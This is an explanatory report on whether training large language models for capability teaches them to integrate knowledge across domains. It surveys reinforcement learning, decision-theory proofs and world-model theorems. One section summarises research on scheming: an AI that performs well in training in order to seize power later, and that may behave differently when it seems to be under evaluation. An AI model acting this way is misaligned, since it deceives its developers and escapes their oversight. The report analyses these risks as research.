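# Does training for capability teach AI systems to integrate knowledge across domains?

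## What it means to integrate knowledge, and what training rewards

An AI system integrates knowledge when it uses a fact or skill learned in one domain to decide what to do in another, without a prompt to recall it. This report concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model can hold an enormous number of facts, but a fact it learned from travel guides may have no effect on how it edits a spreadsheet. Researchers disagree about whether the training that makes models more capable also teaches them to integrate knowledge. Capable models may instead rely on narrow rules, which are learned responses to particular cues. These rules work in the situations that produced them but do not adjust to whatever else the model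 knows.

For example, suppose a company asks an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools, running commands and reading the results) to repair a payment system that rejects a few hundred genuine payments as duplicates on one night each autumn. The payments table doesn't allow two rows to have the same card number and the same local time, to the minute. Anyone who works with databases knows that a second row with the same values will fail, but nothing in the database explains why two genuine payments would match. They match because an hour of local time happens twice when the clocks go back at the end of daylight saving time, so a bus fare paid at 1:30 and another paid with the same card an hour later get the same timestamp.

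To make the repair, the agent also needs to know that a language model works from a limited window of text, and that a long session of reading log files can push its early findings out of that window. An agent that takes this into account writes down which payments it has already restored before it opens the next log, because it might otherwise charge people twice.

### Storing, recalling, combining, acting

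The model has to do four things here, and it can fail at each one separately. It has to store the fact about the clocks in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has to recall the fact when asked, which an exam on time zones would test. It has to combine the repeated hour with the uniqueness rule, because you can't predict false duplicates from either one alone. And it has to act on the result when nobody has mentioned clocks. Only the last two count as integration in this report.

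The difference between storing and recalling a fact can be measured. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it. Two of these were reversed, since a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Part of this gap must come from the stricter test for recall, which required success on all four questions, while storage required success on only one of two tasks. Still, the models had no special trouble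 picking the right answer to a reversed question from a list, which would be unlikely if they had not stored the fact.

A model can also have information and fail to act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text grid containing walls, a key and a locked door. In three of its collisions with a wall, the model correctly reported in a separate query that the direction was blocked, but chose it anyway. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate what the model represented about its situation. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given that information. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving, even though the probes then identified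 its position less often (13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%). On this measure, reasoning made the model's actions fit its information better without making the information more precise. However, the measure depends on an inferred model of what the agent values, which predicted only 29.2% of actions before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing evenly among four. The wall collisions are easier to interpret, but there are only three of them.

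A similar mismatch appears in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), where the task was to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The standard rule adds a bonus to rarely tried options and then picks the option with the highest total. Google's Gemma2 27B wrote out the rule and computed the totals, and 89% of its workings were correct, but it still did not reliably choose the right option.

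Both tests are much easier than the payment repair. Each stayed within one small domain, and the model was given everything it needed or had already produced it in its own working. The second test even told the model to act on its figures.

### What each stage of training scores

Whether a model learns to do better than this depends partly on what its training rewards. Developers train models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for policymakers, describes these stages roughly as follows.

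In pretraining, a model trains on billions or trillions of examples. For text, the score at each point is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The ability to use its knowledge for other purposes improves the score only as far as that ability helps the model predict.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of example answers written by demonstrators, and rewards the model for reproducing them. If an engineer's answer includes a check for clock changes, the model learns to write that check in similar cases, but it may or may not learn why the check is necessary.

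In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a model of people's preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of the update. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the score the model would be expected to get, from the attempt's score, then shifts the parameters by that amount in the direction that makes the attempt more probable. This update applies to the whole attempt, so if the agent fixed the payment table after one useful check and forty minutes of pointless reading, both the check and the reading become more likely.

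An episode is one such attempt from start to finish. Older reinforcement learning for language models used episodes of a single step: one prompt, one response, one score. An agent's episode is longer. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment changes in response. As *TAPO* (2026) notes, the signal of success or failure typically arrives only at the end. Zhang and colleagues write the two objectives as follows:

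- one response: maximise E[ r(a) ], the expected score r of the response a;
- many steps: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], the expected sum of the rewards R for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The horizon is the number of steps. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps before anything is scored, so nearly all the terms in that sum are zero.

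The word "episode" can mislead, however. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that developers choose to call an episode (a game of chess, a chat with a user) from the span of time over which training pressures the model to do well. He considers an agent that can each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. In earlier experiments with simple agents, one common family of algorithms learned to take the point. Another algorithm sometimes learned to give away the 10 points nearly 90% of the time, although its designers had set it to ignore the rewards of later days. So to know which behavior gets credit, one has to look at how the training updates work. For example, if the payment agent's notes help only in tomorrow's session, and the grader scores each session separately, training may never reward the agent for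 taking its own forgetting into account.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training with a single score at the end of each long episode. The trained model completed more tasks. But when both versions faced the same situation, the trained one made the better next move in only 46.8% of situations on a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game. It did better after the researchers inserted a mistake, making the better next move in about two thirds of cases and going on to finish the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original. During training on the coding task, the score for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

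Long episodes can therefore strengthen behavior that appears only over many steps, such as recovering from a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show that this behavior involves integrating knowledge. A model might recover by applying other knowledge to what went wrong, or it could equally be following a rule such as "when a test fails, reread the error message", which would earn the same reward.

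### Why self-knowledge raised the question

Much of the interest in this question comes from work on deception. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. His own rough estimate is that the probability is about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than human, coherently goal-directed, situationally aware, and trained on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. Because this estimate assumes situational awareness, it doesn't measure how likely such awareness is to arise.

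He uses "situational awareness" to mean that the model understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the world. He considers it one of three prerequisites for scheming. The others are that the model cares about what happens after the episode ends, and that it aims at reward because it expects this to give itself or other AIs power later.

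Carlsmith divides the information involved into two kinds. General information is about the world at large, including how machine learning works. Self-locating information is about the model's own place in that world, such as which model it is, which company is training it, and what the reward is. In the payment example, "language models have limited windows" is general, and "my own window is nearly full" is self-locating. He thought it very plausible that models would absorb a lot of general information, since so much of it is in their training text, but he was somewhat less sure about the self-locating kind. The models of 2023 could say what they were called and who had made them, but they had been trained to give that reply, and it was unclear how much they used the information for anything else.

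He did not find this reassuring. He argued that if a model's statement about itself fits with the rest of its behaviour as coherently as real understanding would, we should by default take the understanding to be real. He expected many kinds of advanced system to have situational awareness, because it helps with their tasks and the information is available. A robot butler, for example, has to know where its own body is to avoid damaging the house plants. He thought coding might be an exception. He also noted that a schemer might need very little self-locating information, since a model could conclude that, whoever it is, scoring well will probably serve its goals.

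Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the same term for something more demanding. They define situational awareness as the skill of identifying which knowledge is relevant to the model and its present context, and applying it when choosing actions. They note that language models have a great deal of factual knowledge but do not reliably apply it in all contexts. In their own test, an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about its architecture and training. This result shows recall prompted by the questions, rather than the full skill they define. Ngo and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with agents that use such information robustly without specific prompting, and they treat prompted use as a step towards that.

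The two definitions differ in whether a system must act on what it knows or only recall it. A system that has knowledge about itself may not use it when planning. The payment agent may explain the limits of its memory correctly when asked, then read forty log files without taking a note. Scheming requires a system to use such facts in its plans. A would-be schemer with the same defect could describe its training but would not take it into account when deciding what to do.

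### Three hypotheses

There are three broad views of where integration comes from. The scale hypothesis is that it comes from model size and the amount of pretraining, so a large enough network will connect what it has learned regardless of later training. The reward hypothesis is that it comes from training on tasks that can't be done well without it, with long-horizon reinforcement learning as the usual candidate. The narrow-rules hypothesis is that models can get nearly all the available reward by using rules tied to particular cues, so integration stays patchy however capable the model becomes.

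The three imply different results across checkpoints (copies of one model saved at successive points in training), across model sizes, and for facts that no training task rewarded the model for using.

| Hypothesis | Across checkpoints of one model | Across sizes, same training | Knowledge that training never rewarded using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Rises through pretraining, then levels off | Rises steadily with size | Used about as well as other knowledge |
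| Reward | Rises when tasks that need integration enter training | Differs little once models have learned the tasks equally well | Used more than before, because a general habit carries over |
| Narrow rules | Rises only on the kinds of task trained | Larger models cover more situations, with gaps in unfamiliar ones | Unused, even where the model can state it |

The last column matters most for distinguishing the reward hypothesis from the narrow-rules hypothesis. Suppose that training on a thousand software repairs teaches an agent to consider clock changes. Both hypotheses can explain that. They differ on whether the agent also becomes more likely to consider the limits of its own memory, if none of the repairs depended on them. If it does not, then the training taught it about clocks rather than how to integrate knowledge.

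Real models rarely offer a clean comparison on any of the three counts. Developers seldom hold training fixed while they change size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training, while recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. If a newer model integrates knowledge better than an older one, either set of changes may be responsible. The hypotheses are also partly compatible, since size might determine how much knowledge a model has to combine and later training how much of it the model uses. One result already counts against the simplest version of the scale hypothesis. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models had stored more facts but that size alone did not necessarily make them better at recalling those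 facts, and recall is less demanding than integration.

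## Arguments that long and varied tasks reward integration

The reward hypothesis rests on a selection argument, which reasons from what tasks demand to what training on them will produce. It has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation raises the score.
2. A long task contains many points at which a fact from some other domain decides whether the next step is right.
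3. Over a varied set of tasks, the combinations of fact and situation are too numerous for a model to learn one by one.
4. A general ability to find and use relevant knowledge also works for combinations that the model has never met.

If all four hold, a model with the general ability will outscore a model that relies on separate rules, and training will strengthen that ability.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 facts might matter to an office agent, in 1,000 kinds of situation. That makes a million pairs of fact and situation. If a situation requires two facts at once, as the payment repair did with the repeated hour and the uniqueness rule, there are about 500 million combinations, and no training run will contain a useful example of each.

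Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* made a detailed version of this argument in 2022. She imagines a company that trains a single model, first to predict and imitate, then by reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematical puzzles and strategy games to software and business advice. She argues that a model can predict many kinds of text fairly well using crude statistics of language, and can predict a single narrow genre, such as wedding announcements in the *New York Times*, by memorising every sentence it has seen. Neither method gives high accuracy on many genres at once, so she thinks training pushes the model to learn deeper principles, such as how cause and effect work, which also apply outside the training text. She expects reinforcement learning on hard and diverse tasks to push further in the same direction.

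Cotra's contrasting examples are OpenAI Five, which plays Dota, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft. She suggests that they arguably memorised large numbers of move sequences and low-level tactics, because they had played far more games than any human. Each game involves thousands of decisions, so on her account length alone doesn't make memorising hopeless, and tasks must also be varied. An agent that spends all its thousand-step episodes repairing one company's payment system may just learn that system's quirks.

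Using Cotra's essay as evidence for the reward hypothesis is also somewhat circular. She assumes that this kind of training will eventually produce a model able to do frontier science by itself, then argues that such a model would need broadly applicable understanding. That inference is reasonable, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning on the tasks developers actually use will produce such a model.

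### The same argument for self-knowledge

Ngo and colleagues apply the argument to a model's knowledge of itself, which they say would raise the reward in three cases. A model that answers questions can state the right degree of confidence if it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. A model that follows requests does better if it understands what people usually want from AI systems and how those systems commonly fail. A model choosing between two plans can better tell which one it is more likely to complete if it knows its own abilities. The payment agent, for example, might have to choose between reading forty log files itself and writing a short script to search them.

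They say only that future models "may" use self-related information for these reasons. That caution is appropriate, because a model might be rewarded for good calibration after learning just to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, which requires very little knowledge of itself.

Cotra is more confident. She grants that GPT-3, released in 2020, had only superficial self-knowledge. It had information about language models and OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training, which suggests that it couldn't use that information even in the task it was trained for. She expects her imagined model to be very different. Much of its reward would come from human judgments, so its training would contain a lot of evidence about what the judges like and what they fail to notice. Its developers would tell it that it was an AI to make it a better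 assistant. They would also want it to do machine learning research, and a model can't design training runs for systems like itself without understanding how such runs work. She concludes that "I am a machine learning model" would be as obvious to it as the fact that dropped objects fall.

Machine learning research is the most persuasive of these examples because the knowledge is part of the task. But it supports a narrower conclusion than she draws, since a model that uses this knowledge to design training runs may still not use it when repairing a database.

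### How length raises the stakes

A simple calculation shows why this argument focuses on long tasks. Suppose that each step in a task independently has a 1% chance of needing a fact from another domain, that an agent never supplies such facts, and that a single miss fails the task. If every other step goes well, the agent's chance of finishing a task of n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. Perfect integration could therefore raise the agent's success rate by at most about 10 percentage points on the 10-step task, but by as much as 99 points on the 500-step task.

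The calculation assumes that misses are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Both assumptions make the fall steeper than it would usually be. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a small model better at recovering from inserted mistakes, and a set of rules for the most common cases would also help.

A long task offers a large reward for integration, but training may not find it. In the 500-step case, about seven attempts in a thousand succeed, and these are exactly the attempts in which no step needed an outside fact. If the algorithm strengthens what the agent did in those attempts, it strengthens behaviour that involved no integration. Reinforcement learning can select for integration only if the agent already integrates knowledge in some of its successful attempts.

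### The value of a free fact

A mathematical proof shows that relevant knowledge improves decisions, at least for an idealised agent. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good took up a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed about betting on a horse. The horse's chance of winning may be one number given only its jockey's name and another given much more information. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second number if both are correct relative to their evidence.

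Good answered that an agent never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and describes earlier versions of the idea, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose the payment agent has found a batch of rejected payments and can either restore them or leave them alone. It estimates a 60% chance that they are genuine rather than duplicates. Restoring genuine payments earns 10 points, restoring duplicates loses 20 because customers pay twice, and leaving the batch alone scores 0 in either case.

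- If the agent decides at once, restoring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it leaves the batch alone and gets 0.
- If it first recalls the repeated hour, and this settles whether the payments are genuine, it restores them in the 60% of cases where they are and leaves them otherwise. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The general proof follows the same lines. An agent that decides at once must pick one action to cover every possible result of the observation, while an agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result. Write f(j, k) for what action j is worth if the result is k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

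Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

because adding up the best entry for each result can't give less than the total for any single action.

The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result. In the example, restoring the payments is worthwhile only if the chance that they are genuine exceeds two thirds. A clue that could move the agent's estimate to either 65% or 50% would therefore be worth nothing, because the agent would leave the batch alone in both cases. This matters for the selection argument because training can reward a model for recalling a fact only when the fact changes what the model does.

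Good argued that his theorem applies to using evidence an agent already has, as well as to gathering new evidence. He treated existing evidence as a kind of record, and consulting that record as an observation like any other, provided that doing so takes negligible effort. On this view, the theorem also covers integration, where a model uses facts already in its parameters.

The conditions are demanding, however. The agent has to maximise expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) and correctly revise its probabilities in light of what it learns. Looking must also leave the outcomes unchanged, and this condition fails if a grader marks down any agent that opens the time-zone file. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false. Wheeler describes a traditional reply that apparent exceptions involve some hidden drawback to learning.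 Searching a very large store of knowledge may well have such a drawback.

The original proof assumes that the agent learns something for certain, but a language model's recall is often unreliable. This condition is easier to relax. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) proved the same result for an agent that learns from uncertain information, as long as it revises its beliefs using a rule developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

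Good's theorem assumes an agent that acts on its own calculations, and real models don't reliably do even that. In the experiment on repeated choices, Gemma2 27B worked out which option had the highest total and then often failed to pick it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that using relevant knowledge can increase reward, but it describes an agent that already uses knowledge perfectly. It can't show whether training will turn a model into anything like that agent.

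### What competence requires an agent to learn

A more recent result assumes a level of performance instead of ideal rationality. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

Their environment has a finite set of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to each next state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the full current state and can get from any state to any other. They define a "world model" as a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

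A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The authors assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. This is the regret bound, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's probability of success may fall short of the best possible.

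They recover the model from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that a push opens a certain door 70% of the time, and nobody outside the agent knows this. An observer asks the agent to push the door ten times, and to commit beforehand to the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 6, the better choice is "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of coming true. When r is 7, the better choice is "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. An ideal agent will therefore switch from "more than r" to "at most r" when r rises from 6 to 7, and the observer can work out from this that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. If the agent had to push the door a hundred times and switched when r reached 70, the range would shrink to about 69.4–70.4%.

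That is why deeper goals give a more accurate model. For an agent that is less than ideal, the switch comes at a less exact point, and the theorem limits the error of the estimate P̂ as follows:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, an agent with δ = 0.1 has an error of at most 0.097 at depth 51 and 0.031 at depth 501. Depth can also make up for poor performance, since an agent that achieves only a tenth of the attainable success at depth 501 still has an error of at most 0.092. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that often fails at long goals may still need an accurate model to succeed as often as it does.

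The bound is much less informative about rare events. An event that happens on one night in 365 has a probability of about 0.0027. At depth 501 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.0035, which is larger than that probability, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that there can be unlikely transitions that an agent doesn't have to learn, and the autumn clock change might be one of them.

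The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. If a goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it, but not how likely. An agent that prefers pushing the door to pulling it makes the same choice whether the chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can usefully bound the probabilities by observing even a perfect agent of this type. For the selection argument, this means that a model trained only on single-step tasks might score perfectly by ranking responses, without a model of their consequences.

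### Which tasks force which knowledge

No real agent meets a regret bound on every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a low average loss seemed to be enough to recover the model.

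Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the theorem that needs only low average loss and also covers agents that choose randomly between actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents if δ is below one half, and to environments the agent can't fully observe.

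Nayebi's proof shows that good performance requires an agent to make the distinctions that matter most to its score, but lets it ignore close ones. The proof treats each test as a bet between two options. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse option loses three quarters of the attainable success, so to keep its loss below 5% it can pick wrongly no more than about 7% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent that picks wrongly every time loses less than 4%.

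The selection argument also depends on which tests the agent faces. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this type can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". He also finds that tests divided into separate blocks favour modularity, which roughly means that the agent keeps the information for each block apart, and is close to the opposite of integration. If every coding task in training needs only facts about code, and every medical task only facts about medicine, an agent can do well while keeping the two kinds of facts separate. The argument therefore requires varied tasks that also cross the boundaries between domains.

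### A model that nothing consults

Even where these theorems apply, they concern what information an agent's behaviour contains, not how the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows that the policy (the rule that turns goals and past events into actions) encodes a world model, but does not show that the agent plans with it.

An extreme case is an agent that looks up its actions in an enormous table, which lists the right action for every goal and every history. The recovery procedure depends only on what the agent would do, so it would extract accurate probabilities from this agent as well as from one that reasons. But the agent looks up each entry without using any of the others. If someone added a new goal, the agent would have no action for it, even though an outside observer could work out the right one from the existing entries.

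A neural network with far fewer parameters than such a table has entries can't work this way, which is a good reason to expect it to share some knowledge between goals. But this argument again relies on the premise about numbers, which the theorem doesn't establish. A network could also fall somewhere in between, with one partial model for navigation and another for repairs. Richens and colleagues suggest that some sets of simple tasks would give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, "in principle", to any task, but to count as integrating that knowledge, the agent would have to do so in practice.

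The theorem also implies little about what an agent knows about itself. The probabilities it recovers describe how the environment responds to actions. They don't cover the agent's own memory, its training or how it is scored, except where these affect the states that its goals involve.

### From general reasoning to reasoning about oneself

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue on logical grounds that any general improvement in a model's reasoning must also improve its reasoning about itself. They call this the Inward Turn Principle. If they are right, training models on mathematics and code will produce situational awareness whether or not any task rewards it. They don't claim that current models are dangerously aware or that catastrophe must follow.

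Their proof has three main steps:

- A rule of inference that is valid for statements about the world is equally valid for statements about the reasoner.
- A "general purpose" improvement in reasoning about the world therefore carries over to reasoning about oneself, because the same parameters process both.
- Models already have some true premises about themselves, such as who developed them. A better reasoner can derive more conclusions from these premises, and so has more situational awareness.

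The first step is true. Anyone may conclude that the match is off from "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining", and the same form of inference applies to "if I am under test, someone will read this" and "I am under test".

The problem is the term "general purpose". In the appendix, Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that adding medical facts to a model may improve only its medical reasoning, but they exclude such cases because they don't count them as improvements in reasoning. That leaves only improvements that apply to every domain, naturally including the self. But the dispute is over whether training on mathematics and code produces such improvements. A model might learn a method for checking proofs that it uses only when the text looks like a proof.

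Shared parameters make transfer between domains possible but don't guarantee it. The same layers of a network process a sentence about metals and a sentence about language models. They also process both directions of a single fact, yet Calderon and colleagues found that models could often supply a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. The same layers can respond differently to different inputs, and training changes those responses only as far as its examples push them. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a reward for good reasoning judges the structure of an argument and not its subject. But if every argument the grader sees is about geometry, a model that reasons well only about geometry can earn the same reward as one that reasons well in general.

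The last step of the proof has a different problem. It measures awareness by the conclusions a model could derive, whether or not the model derives them or acts on them. If the payment agent never takes notes, it has made no error of logic, because it never began to reason from the limits of its context window.

Sahoo and colleagues also assume that a system whose reasoning improves can still reach every conclusion it could reach before. Training does not guarantee this. In Zhu and colleagues' coding experiment, the quality of single steps fell while the score for whole episodes rose.

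One of their own examples shows how much depends on the model's disposition to make an inference. In it, a model reasons that systems trained with human feedback show strong "preference alignment" (their answers suit people's preferences), that it consistently produces such answers itself, and that it was therefore probably trained with human feedback. They describe this as modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. But the example infers P from Q, which is not valid. Ravens are black, but a black cat is not a raven. The conclusion may still be a sensible guess about the best explanation. Whether a model should make that guess depends on what else could explain the evidence, such as supervised fine-tuning on polite example answers, and a better reasoner might well decline to make it.

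A weaker claim survives these objections. Sahoo and colleagues infer that no general method can improve a model's reasoning about the world while provably preventing any improvement in its reasoning about itself. That is plausible, since nobody knows how to guarantee such a separation, but the lack of a guarantee against transfer does not prove that transfer will happen. They propose checking for it by giving a model the same tests before and after any training meant to improve its reasoning. Some of the tests would check whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under evaluation, and all of them would look like ordinary use.

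## Arguments that narrow rules are enough

A model can earn most of the reward without covering every combination of fact and situation. If a modest set of rules handles the most common situations, someone can accept the selection argument's premise about the number of combinations and still doubt its conclusion. Other doubts concern how hard it is to find relevant facts, how little a model can learn from one score, and the kind of habit that reinforcement tends to build.

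### The commonest needs come first

A grader scores what a model produces, not how the model arrived at it. If the payment agent checks for clock changes, it gets the same score whether it reasoned from how local time works or learned to run that check on any table with a timestamp column. The model is also likely to learn the specific rule first, because the training algorithm can only strengthen behavior the model has already produced, and common situations give the algorithm the most opportunities to do so.

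The 500-step task gives an idea of how far rules can go. Each step had a 1% chance of needing a fact from another domain, and an agent that never supplied such facts finished 0.7% of its attempts. Suppose that these needs come in 10,000 kinds, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The n commonest kinds then make up this share of all needs:

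(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000).

For the 100 most common kinds, this is 5.19/9.79, or 53%. An agent with a rule for each of them fails on 0.47% of steps instead of 1%, so it finishes the 500-step task about 9.5% of the time (0.9953⁵⁰⁰). The table shows the success rate for other numbers of rules and task lengths.

| Rules learned | Share of needs covered | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
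|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 30% | 93% | 49% | 3% |
| 100 | 53% | 95% | 62% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 98% | 79% | 31% |
| 8,100 | 98% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

On ten-step tasks, an agent with 100 rules succeeds 95% of the time, so it has little more reward to gain by learning anything more general. On the 500-step task, the same agent succeeds only 10% of the time, and it needs about 8,100 rules to succeed 90% of the time. The later rules are also much harder to learn because the needs they meet come up less often. The most common need comes up about once in every two episodes, the 100th most common about once in 200, and the 8,100th about once in 16,000.

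A weak general ability that supplies a missing fact of any kind one time in ten helps an agent with no rules about as much as the rule for the most common need. Either one raises the agent's success rate on the long task from 0.7% to 1.1%. For an agent with 100 rules, the ability helps as much as about 60 more rules, and for an agent with 1,000, about 260 more. An agent without rules needs five outside facts in an average attempt, so if it supplies one, it will usually fail on another. Once rules cover the common needs, a single extra fact is more likely to save the attempt.

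So narrow rules earn the early reward, but the agent is still under pressure to learn something more general. That pressure grows as developers demand more reliability over longer tasks, because each further gain in reliability takes more rules than the last. It eventually eases if the agent learns so many rules that they cover nearly every case. As with the selection argument, though, training can strengthen a general ability only if the agent already has some of it.

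### The cost of finding what is relevant

A general ability also has to find the right fact among everything the model knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought nobody understood how a mind could do this. In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), he distinguished specialised mental systems, or modules, from the processes behind thinking and forming beliefs. He wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" in studying those processes, perhaps because they are not modular.

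Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, a name borrowed from a narrower puzzle in AI about how to describe the effects of an action in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is, but not of the teapot's location or the room's temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, though, the spoon has moved too. Fodor claimed that anything could be relevant, so designers can't list in advance which facts to check. Relevance also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that it has exposed part of the shelf.

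*Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about what might go wrong. A robot has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without noticing that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out every consequence of an action before acting. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. A third robot, which is supposed to consider only relevant consequences, is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

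An agent that wrote out everything that might be relevant to the payments table would fill its context window before it repaired anything. A narrow rule avoids this problem. If a timestamp column triggers a check for clock changes, the agent doesn't have to consider what else it knows about time, payments or buses.

Shanahan and Baars think Fodor exaggerated how much computation searching takes. The number of steps a computer needs to find an entry in an ordered tree grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size, so searching a tree with a billion entries takes about 30 comparisons. They also call the design of Dennett's robot absurd, because the robot considers every irrelevant consequence in turn. In their proposal, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for access to a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. Each specialised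 process helps to determine what is relevant, so no central process has to sort through everything.

Fast search doesn't fully answer Fodor, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the puzzle is how a system could work out that those topics were relevant. An agent that searches its memory for reasons why an hour might repeat will soon find the clock change, but if it suspects a faulty card reader, it will search for something else. Shanahan and Baars also note that a relevant conclusion may follow from beliefs that show no sign of being relevant, although they treat this as a separate limit on human reasoning. The payment repair is one such case, since neither the fact about clocks nor the uniqueness rule mentions false duplicates.

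A language model processes each token through many operations in parallel, so unlike Dennett's robots, which examine their facts one by one, it may recall a useful fact without a deliberate search. But the missed recall that Calderon and colleagues found shows that parallel processing doesn't guarantee that the model will recall the right fact. The frame problem is a reason to expect integration to be patchy or to require a lot of computation, but not to think it impossible, since people manage it, if imperfectly.

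### When ignoring information improves a decision

Narrow rules might be better even if searching took no time or effort. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review evidence that people and computer programs can predict more accurately by ignoring some of their information. They contrast this with I. J. Good's view that leaving recorded observations unused is irrational.

One example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure. To guess which of two cities has more people, someone using the rule checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. They stop at the first clue on which the cities differ and pick the city it favours. Across 20 data sets on psychological, biological, sociological and economic questions, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple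 regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. It used an average of 2.4 clues per judgment, compared with 7.7 for regression.

To explain this, Gigerenzer and Brighton divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

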